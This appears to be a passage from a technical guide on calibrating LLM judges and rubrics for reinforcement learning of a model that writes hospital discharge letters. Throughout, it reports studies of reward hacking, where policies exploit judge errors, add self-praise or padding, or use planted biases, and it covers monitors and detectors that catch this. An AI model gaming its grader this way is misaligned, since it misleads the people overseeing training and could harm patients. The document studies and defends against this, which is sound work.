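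Bansal and colleagues warn that a small group's blind spots can spread through a rubric to everything the trained model does. For example, if a nurse rejects one letter for sounding too informal and that objection becomes a criterion, it affects every letter the hospital sends.

A second nurse, preferably from another ward, should therefore read part of the same stack independently. The two can then discuss their differences before adding anything to the rubric. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed significantly more once they shared a rubric, and a project in which a physician-led panel keeps refining a set of yes/no criteria. An objection that only one nurse raises may be a matter of taste if it concerns tone or layout, but not if it concerns a dose or a warning sign.

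Two nurses can agree and still be wrong about what patients understand, because both have read medical language for years. "Take on an empty stomach" is clear to them, but some patients won't know how long to wait after a meal. The developers could ask a few former patients to read ten of the highest-scoring letters and explain in their own words what they would do at home. The nurse may want to change some decisions after hearing the answers.

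## Revising the rubric and the judge prompt before training

After the reading session, the developers have a list of letters on which the judge and the nurse disagree. A fix that doesn't address the cause of a disagreement can make things worse. For example, if the nurse misread one letter and the developers add a criterion because of it, the judge will apply that misreading to every letter.

### Sorting the disagreements

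| Cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion is unclear | Two people apply it separately and reach different verdicts | Reword or split it, and have the nurse relabel the letters it affects |
| A criterion is missing | Every verdict is right, but the nurse still wouldn't send the letter | Add a criterion, unless a second nurse thinks the objection is a matter of taste |
| The judge misapplied a clear criterion | Two people agree with each other but not with the judge | Leave the rubric alone and change the judge prompt, or the judge |
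| The nurse was inconsistent | The nurse decides differently on seeing the letter again | Correct the label and change nothing else |

The developers should first show the nurse the letter again without the judge's verdict, since this takes a minute and may settle the matter.

The fifth cause, which accounts for a few disagreements, is that the judge can't see what the nurse knows. The nurse may reject a letter because the patient can't swallow tablets, although the note doesn't mention it. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, studied this problem at Meta with a judge of computer code. The correct verdicts came from tests that the judge never saw. A second model read what the judge would read, plus the correct verdict, and set aside any case whose verdict it couldn't explain. When the judge had no reference solution, the second model set aside 12 of 13 failures and none of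 72 passes. Two teams of engineers then read 25 of the failures it had set aside, without knowing the outcome. One team recognised two of them as wrong, and the other recognised three. No wording of the prompt would have helped the judge with such cases, so the hospital would have to give the judge more information or leave those letters out of the calibration set.

### One revision from start to finish

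Suppose the nurse rejected several letters that listed every medicine and dose but not when to take them. The developers then changed the medicines criterion to "The letter names each medicine, with its dose, and says when to take it." They had the judge apply it to a fixed set of 100 labelled letters, of which the nurse had marked 60 as meeting the new criterion and 40 as failing it (all figures are invented). The judge passed 57 of the 60 letters that met the criterion, but also 18 of the 40 that failed it.

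In 15 of those 18 letters, every medicine was there but at least one had no time. A second nurse credited eight of the 15, having assumed that a letter needs times only for new medicines. The criterion was therefore unclear, and it also tested two things. The developers split it:

- **Medicines (+5).** The letter names every medicine that the note lists for use at home, with the dose stated in the note.
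- **Timing (+3).** For every medicine it names, the letter gives the time of day or the interval stated in the note.

The nurse has to relabel only the 40 faulty letters, because a letter that met the joint criterion also meets both halves. The developers then score the same 100 letters again.

| | Joint criterion | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Good letters with full credit | 57 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
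| Faulty letters with full credit | 18 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The true negative rate rises from 0.55 to 0.75, while the true positive rate falls from 0.95 to 0.90 because the judge now has two chances to deny credit that a letter deserves. Youden's J rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Nine faulty letters lost undeserved credit and one gained it. If the split had made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. The split also helps training because a letter with a complete list but one missing time can now earn 5 of the 8 points instead of nothing.

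### Rules for repeating the loop

The developers should change one thing at a time. If they had rewritten the judge prompt along with the criterion, they wouldn't know which change removed the false credits and which caused the three extra missed credits.

They should also keep every past failure as a permanent test and run all of these tests after each change. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added sensible-looking general rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model that answered questions from documents. The model then passed 9 of 30 test cases, down from 26. Judge prompts can regress in the same way. Shahidi and colleagues revised a deployed judge's prompt and tested it on 16 older code changes, from the period its developers had tuned the previous prompt for. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale much like kappa, fell from 0.50 to −0.02.

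Repairs tend to make grading stricter, because each wrongly credited letter suggests another reason to fail. *AutoRefine* therefore requires every new reason to fail to come with a reason to pass.

The developers compare versions on the fixed set and save the held-back letters for one final score, because choosing the version that scores best on those letters would overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten versions of a prompt are each right 85% of the time on one criterion, and the developers test them all on 60 held-back letters. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 7 points too high. Real versions share many errors, so the overstatement is smaller.

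A large drop on that final score suggests that the prompt fits the calibration set instead of the task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted a judge prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 answers they had labelled themselves. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on those answers and 0.350 on 108 held-out answers. Kimi K3 scored 0.712 and 0.711 with the same prompt. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be chance, since its exact agreement fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%. The researchers still switched to Kimi, which they could do only because they had held back some labels and tried other judges.

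### What to put in the judge prompt

An invented prompt for the hospital's presence criteria might read:

> Decide whether the letter meets the criterion. Use only the discharge note as evidence, not your own medical knowledge. If the letter meets only part of the criterion, answer "not met". If the criterion applies to nothing in the note, answer "met". Ignore any statement in the letter about its own accuracy or completeness. Quote the deciding words, then give the verdict.

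The penalties need their own version of the judge prompt, in which the judge checks whether the fault is present. The rule on partial fulfilment follows the *RubricHub* grading prompt and is based more on practice than on experiment. The line about self-praise has better support, because a stricter prompt of this kind halved the average score of a policy that had learned to say its answers were correct.

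Worked examples (sample responses with correct verdicts) help some judges and not others. In *Autorubric*, a paper on an open-source toolkit for rubric judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested them on students' chemistry answers. Adding five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, as 54 verdicts became correct and 32 became incorrect. On a chatbot test, removing the examples lowered two judges' accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 points and raised a third's by 2.1 points.

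Small judges seem to gain the most from examples. On a hate-speech dataset in *AltRA-Test* (2026), examples raised the agreement score of Qwen3 8B from 0.29 to 0.43, while a Gemini Pro model went from 0.50 to 0.51. But on a set of moral judgments, the score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 0.24 to 0.13. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 12 points for three small judges given five examples per criterion. A fourth had no net gain, because it improved by 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), examples raised agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test set had only ten samples. The hospital should therefore check the effect on each criterion. It should also use equal numbers of "met" and "not met" examples, to avoid biasing the judge toward one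 answer, and exclude the letters used as examples from the scoring.

A short quotation with each verdict lets the developers see why the judge went wrong, although the stated reason may not be the real one. Small judges may do better if the verdict comes first, as the earlier comparison found. If the judge can answer "cannot assess", *Autorubric* by default leaves those criteria out of the score, which suits a report but can reward vagueness in training. For example, a letter with 5 of 13 points scores 0.38, but if the judge answers "cannot assess" on a 3-point criterion that the letter fails, the score rises to 5/10, or 0.5. During training, "cannot assess" should therefore count as "not met".

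### Automatic revision of rubrics

A nurse can't revise thousands of prompt-specific rubrics by hand. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, automate the splitting and pruning:

1. A model drafts criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
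3. One filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's answer over GPT-4o's, and another removes near-duplicates.
4. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on 350 difficult answer pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
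| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from showing the rubric writer sample answers, and these have to be good. Final accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o supplied all the samples and 60.3% when a weak model replaced Gemini.

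The adjusted weights matter because criteria that overlap add little information. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the judge's error rate, which falls as this ratio rises:

(Σ wᵢμᵢ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here wᵢ is a criterion's weight, μᵢ measures how well it identifies the better answer, and the matrix Σ in the denominator holds the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. If all criteria are equally good and have equal weights, the ratio grows with the number of effective votes, by the formula given earlier for panels. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria count as 2.5 independent ones and twenty count as 3.0. The adjustment gives overlapping criteria less weight, so two criteria with a correlation of 0.9 would get 0.73 each, compared with 1 for an unrelated criterion with the same variance.

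Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train two small policies on 4,000 everyday prompts. On the hard part of HealthBench, the Qwen policy gained 5.5 points for accuracy and 12.5 for completeness. The method suits the hospital less well. Its first filter is based on the assumption that the stronger model is better on every criterion, so it could delete a criterion that rewards brevity if the stronger model writes more. The adjusted weights also don't reflect the nurse's view that an invented dose is worse than an unexplained abbreviation.

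In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in a rubric rather than for missing detail. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to get full marks while failing the task. The usual judge confirms the full marks, and a quality judge that never sees the rubric confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that catches the flaw. The system accepts the change only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

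The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change. Average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* and 72.1% for the equal-weight version of Shen and colleagues' method. The rubrics grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that were not deliberately flawed. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons.

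The hospital could use this method with the nurse judging quality, since in the published version a model's mistaken objection can end up in the rubric. It should also require that letters the nurse would sign keep their scores after each repair to the rubric, because the published acceptance test rescores only the flawed answer.

### Automatic revision of judge prompts

Other tools leave the criteria to people and rewrite the judge's instructions. *AutoRefine* has a model read each disagreement on about 125 training cases, propose edits and apply them within a length limit, for at most five rounds. It then uses a separate validation set to choose which version to keep. On 85 new coding tasks, 13 of them failures, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of failures, up from 50%, and passed 95% of good solutions, up from 89%. In a second use, the new prompt passed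 18 of 20 good changes, up from 12, but still caught only 12 of 23 bad ones, up from 11. That suited Meta, which wanted to avoid losing good changes, but a judge used as a reward needs to improve more at catching bad ones.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared five optimisers on customer-service conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Two of the optimisers choose worked examples for the prompt. GEPA evolves a population of prompts by having a model reflect on their mistakes, and SIMBA adds rules and examples. The fifth has a strong model write twelve new scoring rubrics, then keeps the best rubric from among these and the current one. None of the five was best for both judges tested.

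At first, the rewritten rubrics helped the most, cutting the judges' average error by 51% to 59% compared with the original prompt. Immediately after the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations, three of the four rubric-only set-ups whose results they list had 8% to 12% more error than the original prompt. All recovered after further optimisation. A set-up that only chose examples for a Gemma judge cut error by less at first, about 40%, but kept that gain through the change. Training also changes the mix of letters, so a prompt closely fitted to the untrained policy's letters could fail as the letters improve. The developers can test for this by scoring the weakest and the strongest labelled letters separately.

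### Deliberately bad letters

Before training, the developers should score some letters that nobody would send. The revised rubric has 13 positive points, and formula 2 gives these results when the judge makes no mistakes.

| Test letter | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Empty letter | 3/13 = 0.23 | It names no medicines, so it meets the timing criterion |
| Letter for a different patient | −4/13 = −0.31 | None |
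| Full-mark letter padded with general health advice | 13/13 = 1.0 | The padding costs nothing |
| The discharge note, copied unchanged | 11/13 = 0.85 | It loses only the 2 points for jargon |

The developers can repair the timing criterion by applying it to every medicine in the note instead of every medicine in the letter, so that an empty letter scores zero. The program that checks the length limit catches padding, which a judge can miss. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash identified only 2 of the 14 answers that were too long.

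The copied note is the worst result, because a policy can easily learn to copy. If the jargon penalty became 10 points for more than ten unexplained terms, the note would score 0.23, below a letter containing only the medicines and doses (0.38). The developers make each of these repairs separately and rescore the fixed set after each one.

Some tests should start from a faulty note, such as one that omits a dose. The letter should then tell the patient to ask about the dose, not supply the usual amount. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on 150 questions whose honest answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. One question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contained no trials of that use. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", so an answer with that invented figure scored 100, while an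 honest answer scored 36. An attacker exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them.

Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. On 45 of the hardest questions, the share exploited fell from 36% to 22% for the best writer and from 67% to 49% for another. The measured share also depends on who checks the answers. For one set of attacks, three checking models put it at 33%, 67% and 76%. At the hospital, the nurse should do the checking.

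### Best-of-n with a second judge

The reading session included the best of 64 letters for ten notes. The developers now extend that test to 100 notes. The policy writes 64 letters for each note, and the training judge picks its favourite from the first letter alone, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. A reference judge then scores the chosen letters. The results below are invented.

| n | Training judge | Reference judge |
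|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The first column has to rise, because the judge chooses by its own score. The second should rise with it. With 100 notes, a fall of 0.03 could be chance, but the gap between the columns has grown from 0.04 to 0.24. The nurse should therefore read the letters that won at n = 64. Scoring 64 letters for each note on six criteria takes 38,400 calls to the training judge, which costs about $6 with Gemma 4 26B at the earlier price. A good result doesn't guarantee that the judge will work in training, since reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than choosing among 64 letters does.

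### A short pilot run

The last test is to train briefly and check the results. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 321 prompts with complicated instructions and kept 81 others for validation. Experts had written roughly seven criteria for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. The run lasted 50 steps, and judging cost about $12.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. On the validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The usual warning signs were mostly absent. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point stayed low, its answers kept the required format, and their length showed no steady trend. A policy that exploits its judge normally keeps its reward high, so the falling reward suggests unstable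 training more than reward hacking.

The researchers chose step 25 because it had the highest validation score, so the gain of 0.039 is somewhat overstated. They then had GPT-5.4-mini score new answers from the starting model and the step-25 model. The gain was 0.023 (p = 0.243), with scores higher on 25 prompts, lower on 18 and unchanged on 38. This doesn't settle whether the policy improved, because both the answers and the judge had changed, and 81 prompts were too few to reliably detect a gain this small. An 80% chance of detecting an effect requires roughly (2.8 / d)² prompts, where d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, d was 0.13, which calls for about 460 prompts.

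A 50-step pilot at the hospital with the same batch size (32 notes and eight letters for each) needs 76,800 calls, which again cost about $12 with Gemma 4 26B. The developers should save letters from every tenth step and have both judges score the same letters. They should use a few hundred notes for this, and choose the best step on different notes from the ones they use to measure its gain.

### Conditions for starting the full run

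The developers should write these conditions down before the pilot, so that they don't relax one after seeing a promising result. "Experiment" means a study supports either the check itself or the danger it guards against. All the numerical limits are invented.

| Condition | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| On held-back letters, the judge catches at least 80% of failures on every criterion | Experiment | More accurate judges trained better phone agents |
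| The held-back score is close to the score on the fixed set | Experiment | Kochelka and colleagues saw a large drop for one judge |
| Every past failure now gets the right verdict | Practice only | Commey tested answering prompts, not judge prompts |
| Letters by experienced nurses score in the top half for their notes | Experiment | Judges at Meta preferred a model's text to experts' |
| Empty, padded, copied and misdirected letters score as the nurse expects | Practice only | It is cheap and finds obvious loopholes |
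| Three rounds of attack find no full-mark letter that the nurse rejects | Experiment | Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained better policies after such repairs |
| The reference judge's score doesn't fall between n = 16 and n = 64 | Experiment | Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall, though not as a test for starting |
| In the pilot, the second judge also finds an improvement | Practice only | Rao and Callison-Burch's check was inconclusive |
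| The developers have fixed a rule for stopping the run | Practice only | Their pilot peaked halfway through |

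## When the trained model exploits the judge's errors

A judge that passes every check before training still makes some mistakes, and training can reinforce them. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some train a policy with an ordinary judge and have stronger models look for credit the judge shouldn't have given. Others plant a known error in the judge and record when the policy begins to exploit it.

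### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one from the candidates they had compared. They used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, once on 12,519 medical prompts and once on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from *RubricHub*. All four runs used the same training settings.

Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The training judge and the reference judge, which was the panel of three frontier models from that comparison, both scored the answers. They used the same rubrics and formula, so any difference between their scores comes from their verdicts.

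With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then was 0.36 at step 450. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

To find out how much of the progress was false, the researchers looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before:

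exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the hospital's judge newly credits one letter for its medicines (5 points), another for its warning signs (3) and another for its follow-up dates (2). If all three panel models reject the credit for warning signs, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
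|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was false. Some of this is noise, because the policy writes new answers at each checkpoint and a criterion can gain credit by chance. But the same noise affects the runs with the strong judge, where the false share didn't climb.

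Larger policies exploited the weak judge's errors about as often. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with this judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores overall.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed the same split. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall, but most of the computation after step 200 was wasted or harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

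*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares 12 pairs of judge and policy, and also finds that the policy exploits more accurate judges less deeply. Accuracy here means how reliably a judge scores right answers above wrong ones. Its correlation with the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The gap in ability between judge and policy was a weaker predictor of when exploitation started, with a correlation of 0.15 and an interval from −0.52 to 0.72. A better judge should therefore reduce how deeply the policy exploits it, but developers can't assume that exploitation will start later.

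### Watching with a reference judge

In all four runs, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it never indicated when to stop training. A reference judge addresses this problem. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Both judges scored the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. On medical questions, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

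The shape of the two judges' score curves is more informative than the size of the gap between them, which means little because one judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift the reference curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. A bias that grows as the answers change could make it fall. For example, if the reference judge gave longer letters lower scores, its scores would drop as the letters grew, whether or not they got worse.

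The reference judge can also make the same mistakes as the training judge. In the earlier experiments with reasoning judges, some policies learned to mislead a gold judge that had never supplied the reward. Even Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did not always match experts' labels.

The hospital should therefore have the nurse read some letters during the run as well. The best ones are those with new credits that the reference judge rejects, because each contains a specific dispute that the nurse can settle by checking the note. If the reference score falls at two checks in a row while the training reward rises, the developers can stop training, return to the checkpoint with the highest reference score and look for the cause in those letters.

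### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and wrote one sentence describing what the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. The letters in the table are invented.

| What the judge did | Share | Example |
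|---|---|---|
| It accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for each medicine and its dose. The letter names warfarin without a dose. |
| It treated something implied or missing as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning to seek help if the wound bleeds. The letter says "Keep an eye on your wound." |
| It accepted a related statement in place of the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the date of the clinic appointment. The letter says "The clinic will see you again soon." |

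The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed between medicine and science, or between the start and end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking text against a rubric, not the quirks of one model. They didn't test this, and the set-up could also explain the similar proportions. Both judges used the same kind of rubric and the same grading prompt, which covered all the criteria in one call. If many criteria have two parts, any careless judge will often overlook one part.

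The stable proportions suggest that the policy produced more of the near misses that the judge had credited from the start, rather than finding a new kind of error to exploit. Developers can therefore look for near misses that the judge credits in the untrained policy's letters, and expect the same kinds to become more common with training.

Instructions alone don't prevent these errors. The grading prompt required the judge to return "false" if any part of a criterion was missing, yet a missing part accounted for 32.9% of all the false credits. Splitting the criterion, as the hospital did with medicines and timing, removes the opportunity for that error. The quotation that the hospital's judge prompt already requires may help with implied content, since a judge that has to quote the warning about bleeding may fail to find one. Related statements are harder to exclude. The criterion has to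 name the exact content, and the judge prompt could include a near miss as an example of "not met". Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with any of these repairs, so the repairs' effect on the exploitation rate is unknown.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

A panel of three frontier models is expensive, and some developers have no access to one. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of the 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds these answers with and without the rubric:

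gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns the answers a higher probability when its context includes the criteria that prompted them. Suppose the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, so the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to write such letters without the criteria, the average without the rubric might rise to −0.7, and the gap would shrink to −0.1. If the policy then starts replacing doses with reassuring sentences, letters that contain the doses become less probable without the rubric, and the gap widens again.

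In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or began to widen in the middle of training. The researchers also used the gap to pick a checkpoint for policies of three sizes. The panel scored these checkpoints at most 0.13% below the best one, while it scored those picked by training reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. Stopping too late thus did limited harm in these runs, though Yang and colleagues recorded much larger falls.

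The measure depends on the policy being able to write good answers when it sees the rubric, as it could in this study. The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric in its instructions, while the policy trained with the weak judge scored 0.38 without the rubric. But each prompt in the study had its own rubric, which often contained the facts of a good answer, and the hospital's shared rubric doesn't contain such facts. The hospital should still try putting its rubric in the policy's instructions before paying for training, because the letters might already be good enough.

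The gap has other limits. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify what went wrong. They also recognise a peak only after the curve has started to fall, so they need to save earlier checkpoints. And because the comparison is with answers that follow the rubric, it can't reveal faults in the rubric itself.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit one. CHERRL, the test environment introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by adding a single bias on purpose. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature:

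reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers planted four biases, which rewarded particular words, a friendly or blessing tone, a fixed three-part format, and self-praise. Under the self-praise bias, a letter with a rubric score of 0.8 would receive 1.3 if it praised itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with checkable requirements) and HealthBench, for a total of eight runs. Qwen3.5-27B did all the judging.

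The researchers date the onset of hacking using two signals, each smoothed over five steps. The first is the average bonus per answer, for which they try thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. A single bonus is worth 0.5, so an average of 0.08 means that 16% of the answers receive it. The second is the share of the highest-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, for which they try thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. For each of the 12 combinations, they find the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. They take the most common of these steps as the onset and use the earliest and latest as a range.

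The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a good answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer does. If 30 of 100 good letters and 20 of 100 poor ones end with "Wishing you a speedy recovery", the ratio is (30/70) / (20/80), or about 1.7.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset | Range |
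|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature was more strongly associated with good answers. This is probably because training for quality also makes the features of good answers more common, so more answers receive the bonus. If a feature is associated with poor answers, the bonus has to outweigh their low rubric scores. This pattern comes from only six runs, and the ratio is noisy. For the format bias, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

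Hacking started earlier when the bonus was larger. For the word bias on HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70. Once hacking had started, its speed depended more on how easily the policy could produce the feature than on the size of the bonus. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, tone and self-praise in 95% to 100% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. The format shortcut also spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

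So the most urgent biases for the hospital to look for are those that reward something good letters already tend to have, like a warm closing line. These are also the hardest to notice, because a reader sees nothing wrong with the line.

### Why two of the planted biases had no effect

No hacking appeared in two of the eight runs, the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. CHERRL suggests that the features may have been too rare in those tasks for the policy to encounter them, and that longer training might have changed the result, but it tests neither idea.

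*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates whether a loophole is too rare for a policy to learn from the number of rewarded examples the policy meets. That number depends on how often the policy writes the exploit and how often the judge accepts it. In the study's set-up, an exploit that made up about 4% of the answers and fooled the judge about 10% of the time would earn roughly one reward per step. Over 300 steps, that is about 300 rewarded answers, roughly the number at which a policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge. The researchers did not train against another judge because they calculated that it would reward the exploit fewer than 0.17 times per step.

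The hospital can do the same calculation. With 120 notes and eight letters for each, the policy writes 960 letters per step. If one letter in a thousand includes a claim that it is complete, and the judge wrongly accepts that claim half the time, about 0.5 letters per step receive a false reward, or 48 over 100 steps. That is below the study's figure of 300, so the policy might not learn to make the claim. But that figure comes from a different task, and a longer run or a more common phrase could reach it.

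### What the hacking cost

CHERRL tested the trained policies on HealthBench without any bonus. Training with the rubric alone raised the score, but each planted bias removed part or all of the gain.

| Policy | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 47.4 |
| Word bias | 44.4 |
| Tone bias | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 36.1 |

The self-praising policy scored 6.7 points lower than it had at the start. The results were worse for the policies trained on VerInstruct. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the one trained without a bias scored 33.3, but the three that had learned a shortcut scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

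A general benchmark can hide this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluating model favored some of the same features that the planted biases rewarded. A high score on a final test judged by another model is therefore weak evidence that a policy hasn't exploited its own judge.

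### Reading the training logs

Because the onsets of hacking are known, CHERRL can also test tools that look for hacking in training logs. The researchers built one such tool, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores for each step, as a developer would, but not the planted bonus.

The agent first compares early and late answers to find a suspicious feature. It then measures how common the feature is at several points in between, narrows the search to the steps where the feature becomes more common, and reads high-scoring answers from those steps before raising an alarm. The table compares the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same files, and with a simpler monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

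| Detector | Total distance from the true onsets | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps over six runs | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps over six runs | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 steps over six runs | 0 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 steps over three runs | 3 | $0.003 |

RHDA's dates for the onset of hacking were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking set in gradually and the agent's date was 82 steps late but still within the range. The same model did worse without the specialised tools, so the search method seems to matter. In a development run with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

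All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison cannot show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run had one planted bias, with a bonus worth half the maximum rubric score, whereas real biases are often smaller and occur together. The agent is still cheap enough to be worth running, provided someone reads the answers behind each alarm. The hospital's logs contain patients' notes, so the agent would have to use a model that the hospital runs itself.

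### Self-praise and formatting in ordinary training

Policies also learn such habits without a planted bias. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), an early report, He, Li and colleagues trained models to follow instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the models produced odd artifacts and long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. The CHERRL researchers list *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, among reports of flattery, self-praise and padding.

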